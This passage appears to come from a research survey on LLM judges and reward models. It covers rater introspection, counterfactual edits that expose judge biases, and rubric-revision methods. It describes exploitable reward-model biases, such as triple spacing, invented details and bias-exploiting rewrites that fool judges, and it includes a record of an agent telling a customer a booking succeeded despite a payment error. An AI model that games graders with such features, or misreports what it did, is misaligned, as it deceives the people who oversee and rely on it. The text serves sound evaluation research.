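The classifier is still a useful baseline. If a judge's verdicts match human ones no better than predictions from the wording alone do, there is no evidence that the judge assessed the answers. Pairwise preferences are less exposed to this problem, because the wording of a criterion can't be used to predict which response is labeled A when the order is random. But the wording could still affect how often an annotator model considers the criterion relevant, which would change the criterion's coverage.

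### Can raters say why they chose?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives a classic argument against relying on raters' stated reasons to settle which explanation is right. In one of its studies, 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

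Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices by thinking of plausible causes instead of observing their own mental processes. In another study, students read an excerpt from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change the excerpt's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted nearly the same effect.

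A language model that guesses why a rater chose a response also relies on what sounds plausible. If the rater gives the same reason, both explanations may just reflect a common belief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

People can also justify choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. However, some participants who reported nothing wrong still gave explanations that matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered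 something of their real reasons.

A model judge's explanation of its own verdict needs the same caution. Wu also told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this in 1.5% of cases when the conversation still included its earlier reasoning, and in 51.7% when it included only its choice. Six of the models almost always detected the error in both conditions.

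More recent evidence on people is more favorable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of movies. Participants also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they weren't just inferring their reasons from their behavior.

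These findings are compatible with the older ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about an influence that is noticeable and seems a plausible reason, such as the size of a home. A stocking's position among identical ones is neither noticeable nor plausible as a reason. Raters of chatbot answers probably fall in between. A rater who says they chose a response because it included a worked example may well be right, but a rater's denial that length swayed them is less convincing.

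Raters' reasons are therefore useful evidence, but they need testing like any other explanation. If a rater claims to prefer short answers, researchers can check whether that rater picks the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. They could also use Morris and colleagues' method and ask raters to weight a list of criteria that includes suspected confounders such as length. Comparing these stated weights with weights estimated from the raters' choices would show which influences the raters recognize and which they miss.

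## Which tests show that a criterion drives a judgment?

A researcher can test whether a judge rewards bullet points by adding bullets to responses, changing nothing else, and asking for new verdicts. If the verdicts change more often than they do after similar edits without bullets, the bullets influence them. Unlike matching and regression, this method, called counterfactual editing, also holds unmeasured features fixed, provided that each edit changes only one thing.

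### One edit and its control

Suppose a user asks how to keep bread fresh. A researcher has a judge compare responses A and B 20 times, with A first in half of the trials. The researcher then asks a language model to add bullets to A and repeats the comparison against the same B.

| Version of response A | Text | Times the judge picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Keep it in a paper bag at room temperature, and freeze whatever you won't eat within three days. | 8 |
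| Bulleted | Here are two easy ways to keep bread fresh: • Keep it in a paper bag at room temperature. • Freeze whatever you won't eat within three days. | 15 |
| Control | Here are two easy ways to keep bread fresh. Keep it in a paper bag at room temperature. Freeze whatever you won't eat within three days. | 13 |

The bulleted version wins seven more times than the original, which looks like a strong preference for bullets. But the rewriter also added a friendly introduction, and the response grew from 18 words to 26. The control has the same introduction and the same length but no bullets, and it wins five more times than the original. Only the other two wins, or 10 percentage points, can be due to the bullets:

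effect of bullets = Pr(judge picks bulleted version) − Pr(judge picks control)

Two wins out of 20 could easily be luck, so the researcher would average this difference over many pairs. If the side effects of an edit are hard to spot, the control can be an unrelated edit of about the same size, such as rewording a sentence. This control at least shows how much the judge reacts to any rewriting by a language model.

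Some features can be tested without rewriting the answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether claims about an answer affect its score. They left the answer unchanged and appended notes, such as a claim that 92% of reviewers found it helpful.

Xu and colleagues also edited the internal activations of three open-weight judges. They recorded how a judge's activations changed when a misleading cue lowered or raised its score, then added the same change to the activations for answers without the cue. The scores shifted as if the cue were present, and subtracting the change from the activations for answers with the cue restored the original scores. Random changes of the same size moved the scores only about a tenth as much. They caution that this shows the change is enough to bias a score, but not that the cue normally biases scores this way.

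### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Writing a good control by hand for every pair would take too long. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer an automatic alternative for reward models, which also works for judges that compare two responses. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect of a feature:

effect = average of [R(response with the feature) − R(same response without it)]

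RATE estimates how much a feature of a response affects a reward model's score. A language model rewrites the response to add or remove the feature, then rewrites it again to return the feature to its original state. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites, rather than those of the original and the first rewrite, so that side effects that occur in both rewrites cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on movie reviews. RATE compares a rewrite that changes a feature with a second rewrite that changes it back. They chose a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that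 starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o then restored the opening "It was", the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as they added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption could fail for bullets. If the rewriter adds an introduction whenever it adds bullets and deletes the introduction whenever it removes them, the two rewrites still differ in length and tone, and RATE would attribute the whole difference in score to bullets. Better instructions can reduce these side effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*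 (2025), the prompt for making a vague response more specific includes an instruction to keep the length roughly the same.

On real reward models, simple comparisons of responses with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent bias towards length may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

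### Adding the feature and taking it away

Inverse constitutional AI starts by asking a language model to guess why someone preferred a response. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used edits to check how often such guesses are right about a reward model. For each of 300 pairs of responses that the model had scored, the researchers asked for three reasons why one scored higher. They tested each reason by adding the behavior it named to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. A reason passed if adding the behavior raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

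Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed, depending on which of three reward models they explained. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer reasons that had passed over reasons that had failed, but just 48% of the best model's reasons passed. Random edits of the same size would be a useful baseline, because an irrelevant edit can also move a score in the predicted direction.

A suspected criterion can also pass the test because the edit changed something else. One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the suspected criterion is that the response answers directly before giving context. The lower-scored response is muddled and includes a claim that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but that sentence also gave the response the clear and correct answer it had lacked. When the rewriter moved the denial to the end of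 the higher-scored response, the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, but the rewriter had also deleted a closing offer to answer more questions. Two model judges rated this kind of rewrite above 9 out of 10 on average for making only the intended change, so it is still necessary to read some of the edits even when ratings are high.

The smallest edits are the easiest to interpret. To illustrate a preference for assertive wording, He and colleagues changed "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". They inserted six suspected biases of this sort into the rejected responses of a preference dataset, then trained three reward models on the result. On a test of resistance to superficial features, the models scored 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points higher than they did after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. This comparison was needed because the ordinary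 data alone had improved one of the models by six points.

### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Edits can only test features that someone has thought of, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, combined them with an automatic search for features. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score when added, even though a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. They use the judge in place of people, whose opinions would cost more to collect.

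For each of 20 topics, they sampled responses from six models and asked a language model which features distinguished the responses that the reward model scored highly. To get more bad features from the language model, they reversed the scores in the prompt, so that the reward model's highest-scoring responses appeared as the worst. They then tested each feature by editing responses, kept the features on which the reward model and the judge differed most, and asked for variations of those. After several rounds, they repeated the test on new prompts with rewriters from three developers, since different rewriters are less likely to introduce the same side effects.

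The target was Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates on seven of the topics, and ten of the candidates held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The strangest candidate came from questions about politics. A response with a typo led the search to "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score. Two rounds later, this had become "contains extra spacing between words", which raised the score, and then "triple spaces between words". In that round, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 on average, while the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The edit changes no words, so the result is hard to attribute to content or tone.

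A criterion that passes these tests may still be too narrow. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favored a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested responses with any kind of invented detail. Invented details raised the reward model's score by 2.52, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time. The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. The reward model had no preference for lists across a broad mixture of prompts, but it strongly favored them in how-to guides.

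### BiasScope

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for unknown biases in model judges. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of responses, one labeled as better. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites each worse response to exploit one of the biases while trying to preserve its original answer. The judge then compares the responses and explains its verdicts. When it picks the worse response, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning further, and the teacher looks for new biases in that explanation.

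To test a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the worse response in each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, math and code and have objectively correct labels. If the judge then makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias is added to the list for the next round. Biases found this way include a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that exactly match the wording of a source.

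Lai and colleagues applied this to seven open-weight judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found 14 to 48 biases per judge, and the rewrites raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Math had the lowest initial error rates and the largest average increase, at 11.1 points.

The test probably counts too many biases, because it accepts any increase in errors, and a rewrite with no real effect would increase them about half the time. The average increase is also somewhat inflated, because it includes only the biases that passed and is measured on the same pairs used to test them. Llama's 10.8-point rise is far too large to be explained by that selection alone. But the named biases may not have caused it, because a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the wrong answers and could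 have improved them in other ways.

Lai and colleagues checked whether length was the cause. On RewardBench, a more general set of pairs, they compared the biased rewrites with rewrites that exploited only a preference for length, then shortened both to about the length of the original.

| Version of the worse response | Llama: errors | Llama: average tokens | Mistral: errors | Mistral: average tokens |
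|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| Biased | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| Biased, then cut | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Lengthened | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| Lengthened, then cut | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

They conclude that length isn't the main reason, because the biased versions still cause more errors than the originals after being cut. But cutting them lowers the increase in errors from about 21 points to about two. The originals may not be the right comparison, though, since an answer that stops partway looks worse to a judge. Responses that were lengthened and then cut are a better control because they were also rewritten and shortened, and are about as long as the biased versions. Compared with these, the biased versions cause 3.3 more points of error for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. This comparison is still imperfect, since the lengthened responses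 lost about half their text and the biased ones less than a third.

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly whichever response came first. People then removed 163 pairs in which the two responses gave equivalent answers, leaving 1,178. Four of five strong judges did no better than guessing on these pairs. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7%, while the best judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%.

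Biases found in a 1.5-billion-parameter judge can mislead much larger ones. But the error rates don't show how often these biases matter in practice, because the benchmark contains only pairs that a strong judge had already gotten wrong. Some of those pairs may have been hard before anyone edited them. Testing the same judges on the unedited versions of the 1,178 pairs would show how much of the difficulty came from the edits.

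### Reversing the response or the criterion

Edits can also test whether a judge follows a given criterion. For 500 medical conversations, Bagaria and colleagues had Mistral-7B write one response that met a criterion and one that violated it. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed each response separately. It judged the first as meeting the criterion and the second as violating it in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. Two coin flips would do this 25% of the time. A judge that was right about each response 61% of the time, with independent errors, would do about as well as Qwen.

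They then kept the response fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Their earlier finding that the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict might have arisen because some criteria are easier to meet than others. That can't easily explain these reversals, because each comparison involves the same conversation.

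Both models in the experiment have only about seven billion parameters, and either could have caused the failures. Some of the test pairs may also have been faulty, even though the researchers checked them, because it is difficult to write a medical answer that violates exactly one criterion. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current frontier judges. In the flipped-label experiment described earlier, GPT-4o largely followed reversed criteria that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't follow, so this ability varies between models. The test itself still applies to other models, and it takes few enough resources to run on any judge before relying on its rubric.

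### Rules checked case by case

Gajcin and colleagues used a two-part method to explain the verdict on cutting the heads off fish. The first part, CLoVE, checks concepts proposed by a language model against the words that most influenced the judge. It finds those words with LIME, a standard technique that removes words from the input and measures how the judge's output changes. In the fish example, "cut off" pushes the judge towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" push it towards "harmless".

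The second part, GloVE, merges the explanations into rules. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose labels for each group, and keeps the label that best covers the original concepts. It repeats this until the list is short. A typical rule has the form "harmful if the text contains concept u, despite concept v".

The measure of success is fidelity, the share of the judge's labels that the rules reproduce. Across seven datasets, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for the judge Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard. The highest figures come from datasets of harmful requests, where a rule that labeled everything harmful could also do well. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, fidelity was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other.

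Fidelity can be misleading. A baseline decision tree over important words reproduced 63% of LlamaGuard's labels on XSTest, slightly more than GloVE did. But its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken "harmful" labels, was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. The tree evidently matched most of the "harmless" labels but almost none of the "harmful" ones.

Checking the labels of merged concepts usually helped. Without that check, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on the AgentHarm dataset. Removing the check had mixed results for LlamaGuard, with fidelity rising on two datasets.

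The rules didn't clearly help people predict a judge's labels. Eighteen participants each predicted labels for ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with the baseline's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, though they rated GloVE's rules as more useful. No group worked without rules, so we can't tell from this study whether either kind improved understanding. The rules were also often wrong on XSTest, so even someone who applied them perfectly would have made many mistakes.

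The paper describes the concepts as causally verified, but CLoVE intervenes only on words. It doesn't test whether the judgment changes when the idea of cutting off heads is removed from the request and everything else stays the same. The judge might have reacted to the phrase "cut off" regardless of context, in which case the label "distressing imagery" would be plausible but wrong.

### Planting a criterion to test the method

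The edits described so far test individual criteria. A researcher can test a discovery method by making judgments follow a known criterion and checking whether the method finds it, as Findeis and colleagues did with artificial preferences about cats and ice cream.

Wang and colleagues created disagreements with a known cause by changing the scores from two copies of a reward model. They chose a feature, such as section headers, bulleted lists or an opening like "Sure", then gave one copy a bonus for every response with the feature and the other a penalty of the same size. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that might affect them. Their language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when many responses had the feature and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. The exact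 detection rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition.

This test measures how many real criteria a method misses. To measure how many false ones it reports, a researcher could let the two copies differ only in the noise. Any criterion the method then reports to explain their disagreements is false.

Passing both tests would still not guarantee success on real judgments. Headers and lists are easy to see and name, while a real disagreement may stem from several weak preferences that have no obvious name. Planting a preference through instructions can also give ambiguous results. When Maia Polo and colleagues told a judge to penalize headers, their statistical model estimated a larger penalty for lists. Adding a fixed bonus to a score avoids this ambiguity, because the researcher knows exactly what changed.

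### Why there is less evidence about raters

A model judge can assess thousands of edited responses in an afternoon, and its earlier assessments don't affect later ones. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. By contrast, people cast the votes in preference datasets months or years ago, often anonymously, so a researcher has to recruit new raters to learn how an edit would have changed those votes. Each rater should see only one version of a response, since someone who sees both may guess the purpose of the study.

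Suppose an edit changes the raters' choices by 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the study would need about 400 votes on the edited responses and 400 on the controls. At three minutes per vote, testing one criterion would take 40 hours. The new raters may also have different preferences from the original ones.

Researchers therefore tend to rely on substitutes. Wang and colleagues used Claude in place of people. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and verifying them causally. It applied the method to the human preference benchmark RewardBench 2 but skipped the verification step, because there was no model to query again. On safety questions, it found that the odds of being the preferred response were 161 times as high for apologetic refusals. This doesn't show that anyone preferred the apology, because people may just have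 wanted the model to refuse.

This gap matters because explaining a disagreement requires knowing how a criterion affects both the judge and the raters. If adding bullets makes the judge 10 points more likely to choose a response but raters only two points more likely, bullets widen the difference between them by eight points. Since the experiment on raters costs so much more, it makes sense to test the edits on the judge first and recruit people only for the few criteria that clearly change its verdicts. This would miss any feature that affects raters but not the judge, such as the mismatched citations that raters penalized and model judges mostly didn't. Those features have to be found in the raters' own choices or explanations.

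## Can disagreements be used to rewrite the judge's rubric?

Once researchers know where a judge and its raters disagree, they can show those cases to a language model and ask it to revise the judge's rubric. ICAI+ revises individual criteria this way, while other methods revise the whole rubric of a working judge, sometimes over many rounds. A revision helps only if it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong and the raters' verdicts are worth matching.

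### AutoCalibrate: learning from the largest errors

Many early model judges received a scale, such as 0 to 100, but no rules for using it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, blamed this for inconsistent scores. Their method, AutoCalibrate, infers the missing rules from texts that experts have already scored.

GPT-4 first reads a few scored texts and drafts criteria that would explain the scores. It repeats this with many random samples, because any one small sample could be unrepresentative. It then scores the expert-labeled texts with each draft, and the algorithm keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' scores. For each remaining draft, the algorithm collects the texts on which GPT-4 and the experts differed most. GPT-4 sees some of these texts and revises the criteria. The options in the prompt are to modify a rule, paraphrase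 it, add a missing aspect or make any other useful change. Finally, the algorithm picks the set of criteria with the highest correlation from all the drafts and revisions.

The average rank correlation with experts rose from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval, two datasets of news summaries. The baseline was GPT-4 with the same prompt but no criteria, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from revising the criteria and how much from having any at all. The method also chooses the final criteria using the same expert scores it used to draft them, which favors criteria that fit those scores by luck.

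### RubricForge: revising a rubric for agents

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The judge reads a record of what an agent did and decides whether the agent succeeded. The correct answers come from the test environment instead of raters, so rater mistakes can't carry over into the rubric. In τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

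The method, RubricForge, starts with a generic handwritten rubric. In each round, the judge applies a rubric to four training records. A language model then receives the records the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The new rubric has to describe evidence visible in the record, since the judge won't have the outcome when it uses the rubric. The algorithm tests each revision on a separate validation set and finally keeps the rubric that does best there.

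On τ-bench, the judge got 17 of 26 validation records right with the original rubric, and 19, 19, 18, 20 and 18 with the five accepted revisions. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it got 16 of 24 right with the original and 17, 14 and 18 with the revisions. The published algorithm accepts a revision only if it scores at least as high as the best rubric so far. That rule would have rejected both revisions that scored 18 on τ-bench and the one that scored 14 on WebShop, so the runs must have used a looser rule.

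The gains are only three records on τ-bench and two on WebShop. If all five τ-bench revisions had the same true accuracy as the original, 17/26, and made independent errors, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one of them got 20 or more records right. Revisions of the same rubric share many errors, which makes a chance gain less likely, but 26 records are too few to rule one out. Only four of those 26 agents had succeeded, so a judge that marked every agent as failing would have got 22 right.

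The next table shows the results on the 62 τ-bench test records, which played no part in the revisions.

| | Generic rubric | RubricForge | Failing every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 62 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Successes recognized, out of 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Failures passed, out of 52 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three records, and RubricForge was right about all three. If neither rubric were better, three disagreements would all favor the same one a quarter of the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). Quinn and colleagues argue that the kind of error matters more than the total, because passing a failed agent may put a broken system into use, while failing a good one only leads to a retry. They write that RubricForge passes failures about half as often as the generic rubric, but it passed six and the generic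 rubric passed nine, which is a reduction of a third. A judge that failed every agent would score perfectly on this measure, so the results should also include how many successes the judge recognized.

In one of the three records, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The agent passed under the generic rubric and failed under RubricForge's. Quinn and colleagues list the successful authentication criterion as the reason for the failing verdict, although the payment failed, not the login, so a readable rubric can apparently lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason.

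Quinn and colleagues also removed the rubric's five criteria one at a time. The judge got one more record wrong without the criterion that the agent must fulfill the request, and one more right without the criterion about using tools correctly. Removing any of the others left its accuracy unchanged. They conclude that the criterion about fulfilling the request does the most to keep the judge from passing failures, but that conclusion rests on one record.

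The results on WebShop are mixed. The judge's scores ranked the 56 test purchases slightly better with the new rubric, with the rank correlation rising from 0.370 to 0.410. But the average error in the scores also rose, from 0.288 to 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase.

### Keeping the hard cases as well as the rules

Some corrections are hard to turn into a general rule, so Databricks' *MemAlign* stores expert feedback in two forms. According to MLflow, the open-source toolkit that includes it, a "semantic memory" holds guidelines drawn from the experts' explanations, such as judging safety by intent and not just by language. An "episodic memory" holds specific examples, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new case, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples.

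Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used MemAlign at Databricks to correct nine judges of machine learning notebooks written by an AI system. On the worst dimension, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.68 points on a three-point scale. With about 50 labeled examples, MemAlign cut the error by 74% to 89% on the three worst dimensions. Dimensions chosen for their large errors tend to improve somewhat on a second measurement even without a correction, though hardly by that much. The results also come from Databricks, which was testing its own product.

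Nosov and colleagues found that both memories, the guidelines and the stored examples, were essential. Part of the correction is in the examples, so a person who read only the rubric's guidelines would miss part of the judge's policy.

### When the cases change

A rubric that fits past disagreements may not fit future ones. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement caused by a change in the cases the judge scores, even if the judge stays the same. They tested five ways to keep the judge's prompt up to date, using streams of 500 turns from e-commerce chatbot conversations that people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalization. Partway through some streams, they abruptly changed the mix of high and low scores.

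One of the five methods, Rubric Synthesis, rewrites only the rubric. A stronger model uses recent feedback to write six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The method tests all 12 against the current rubric and keeps the best. The table shows how much the smallest version of this method reduced the error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge, compared with never updating the prompt. The figures are medians for streams that began with low scores.

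| Part of the stream | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Just before the change | 54% |
| Just after the change | −8% |
| After the next scheduled update | −4% |
| After the last update | 32% |

After the change, the rewritten rubric did worse than the original prompt, probably because it had become too specialized to the earlier turns. Kleinkop and colleagues caution that they haven't shown this. Methods that added scored examples to the prompt sometimes held up better. With an open-weight Gemma 4 judge, one of these methods kept its average error between 0.53 and 0.57 points throughout.

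Updating the rubric when errors rose, instead of on a fixed schedule, also helped. With a medium-sized version of Rubric Synthesis, this lowered the average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points in the best setting. But the experiment supplied a human score immediately after every verdict. A company that gets few complaints, or gets them weeks later, would notice the rise in errors more slowly.

### Edits that help whatever the disagreement was about

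A rewritten rubric may raise agreement for reasons unrelated to the disagreements that prompted the rewrite. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B used to judge student essays and to check whether responses followed instructions. They didn't use disagreements to choose the edits. The human scores came from existing datasets and stayed the same.

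They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of texts. It is 1 if the orders always match and −1 if they are always reversed. To check whether responses followed instructions, the judges answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each one. For GPT-4o, τ was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in a single call and 0.464 when it answered the same questions in separate calls. In the single call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". A researcher who looked for flaws in the wording of the questions would have missed the main problem.

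Adding examples and context usually improved GPT-4o's agreement with the raters. For word choice in one set of essays, it raised τ from 0.452 to 0.554 for GPT-4o but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.507 for Llama. Both changes are statistically significant, so an edit that improves one judge's agreement with the raters can reduce another's.

A fair test of a method that targets disagreements therefore needs a control in which the same editor makes the same kind of edit to undisputed criteria.

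### Judges can agree more without agreeing with people

Han and Kim (2026) ran such a test in *Agreement Without Alignment* and also asked whether the method needs human labels. When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and one can find such criteria just by comparing the judges' verdicts.

They used five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The cases came from three benchmarks with human labels: SummEval, the medical conversations in HealthBench, and the chatbot dialogues in USR. They split the rubrics into 75 clauses and had every judge apply every relevant clause to a fifth of the cases. They then calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the 23 most contested clauses. They gave it the cases that had split the judges and the judges' reasons,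 but no human labels. Where possible, each new clause included examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

For the control, the same model rewrote 23 randomly chosen clauses that the method hadn't selected. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests to the judges. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's α, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but works for more than two raters. They measured agreement with people differently on each benchmark, so the figures in the third column can't be compared across benchmarks. An asterisk marks differences that are significant after correcting for nine tests.

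| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people | Agreement among judges, compared with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069* | −0.007 | +0.074* |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 | +0.003 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

On SummEval, rewriting the clauses identified from the judges' disagreements made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting random clauses had almost no effect. But the judges came no closer to the human experts, although the uncertainty range (−0.037 to +0.021) allows for a small gain. On all three benchmarks, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the targeted edits than after the random ones, though none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

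The study has some weaknesses. The edits to HealthBench affected only 15% of its test cases, so they could not have changed the overall result much. Three of the judges and the editor are Claude models, so they may interpret the new wording the same way because they are related.

Still, there is reason to expect this outcome, because disagreement among judges can show that a rubric clause is ambiguous but not which reading the raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric favors responses that answer directly, and three of five judges count "it depends on individual beliefs" as a direct answer to the hot dog question, while two don't. An editor can end the dispute by requiring a yes or no in the first sentence. All five judges will then agree, but if the raters do count "it depends" as a direct answer, the rewrite has turned three correct verdicts into wrong ones.

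A rubric rewrite that gives all five judges the same wrong reading is a bigger problem when their scores are averaged. Averaging partly cancels the errors when each judge misreads a different clause, but it can't remove an error they all share.

Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This may not take many labels. Suppose a clause has two readings, and the raters share one and vote in line with it 80% of the time. The majority of nine votes would then identify that reading 98% of the time. Only votes on cases where the two readings lead to different verdicts would count towards the nine.

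### Raters change their criteria as they grade

Rewriting a rubric to match human labels assumes that all the labels follow the same standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often change their standard while labeling.

In a tool called EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria for checking a model's output and writes several possible tests for each, either as code or as a prompt for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the tests that best match those marks. Nine professionals who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, without including hashtags.

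Shankar and colleagues observed that people needed to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by, which they call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing that it was bad.

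A rewritten rubric can achieve less when the rater's standard changes during grading. Suppose a rater grades 100 outputs and relaxes the rule about proper nouns halfway through. If 20 outputs in each half list mostly proper nouns with one exception, the rater will reject the first 20 and accept the other 20. Any rubric that treats these 40 outputs alike will disagree with the rater on 20 of them. A language model that sees these disagreements may invent another difference to explain them. Asking the rater to regrade a sample of early outputs at the end would show whether the standard had changed.

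Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the participants settle on fixed criteria, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to how courts keep refining the law as new cases come up. But their evidence comes from nine people in short sessions, nearly all working on the same task.

Two years later, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raised the question of whether such changes are real. They asked five dietitians, five math teachers and ten ordinary users of such services to write criteria for answers to nutrition or algebra questions. The participants first wrote criteria after reading only the question, then revised or added to them after reading three answers from different models. Five language models did the same.

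The people often added criteria because an answer had left something out or got something wrong. But both people and models also added criteria for features the answers already had, such as clear headings or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data, and ask how much of the drift in criteria is just a reaction to the particular answers shown.

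One dietitian wanted answers about weight loss not to recommend specific diets such as the ketogenic diet, and added paleo and carb cycling to the list of diets to avoid after seeing an answer that recommended them. Here the dietitian seems to have applied an existing standard to a new case. The same dietitian also asked for a bulleted list of foods, which may just reflect the layout of the answers.

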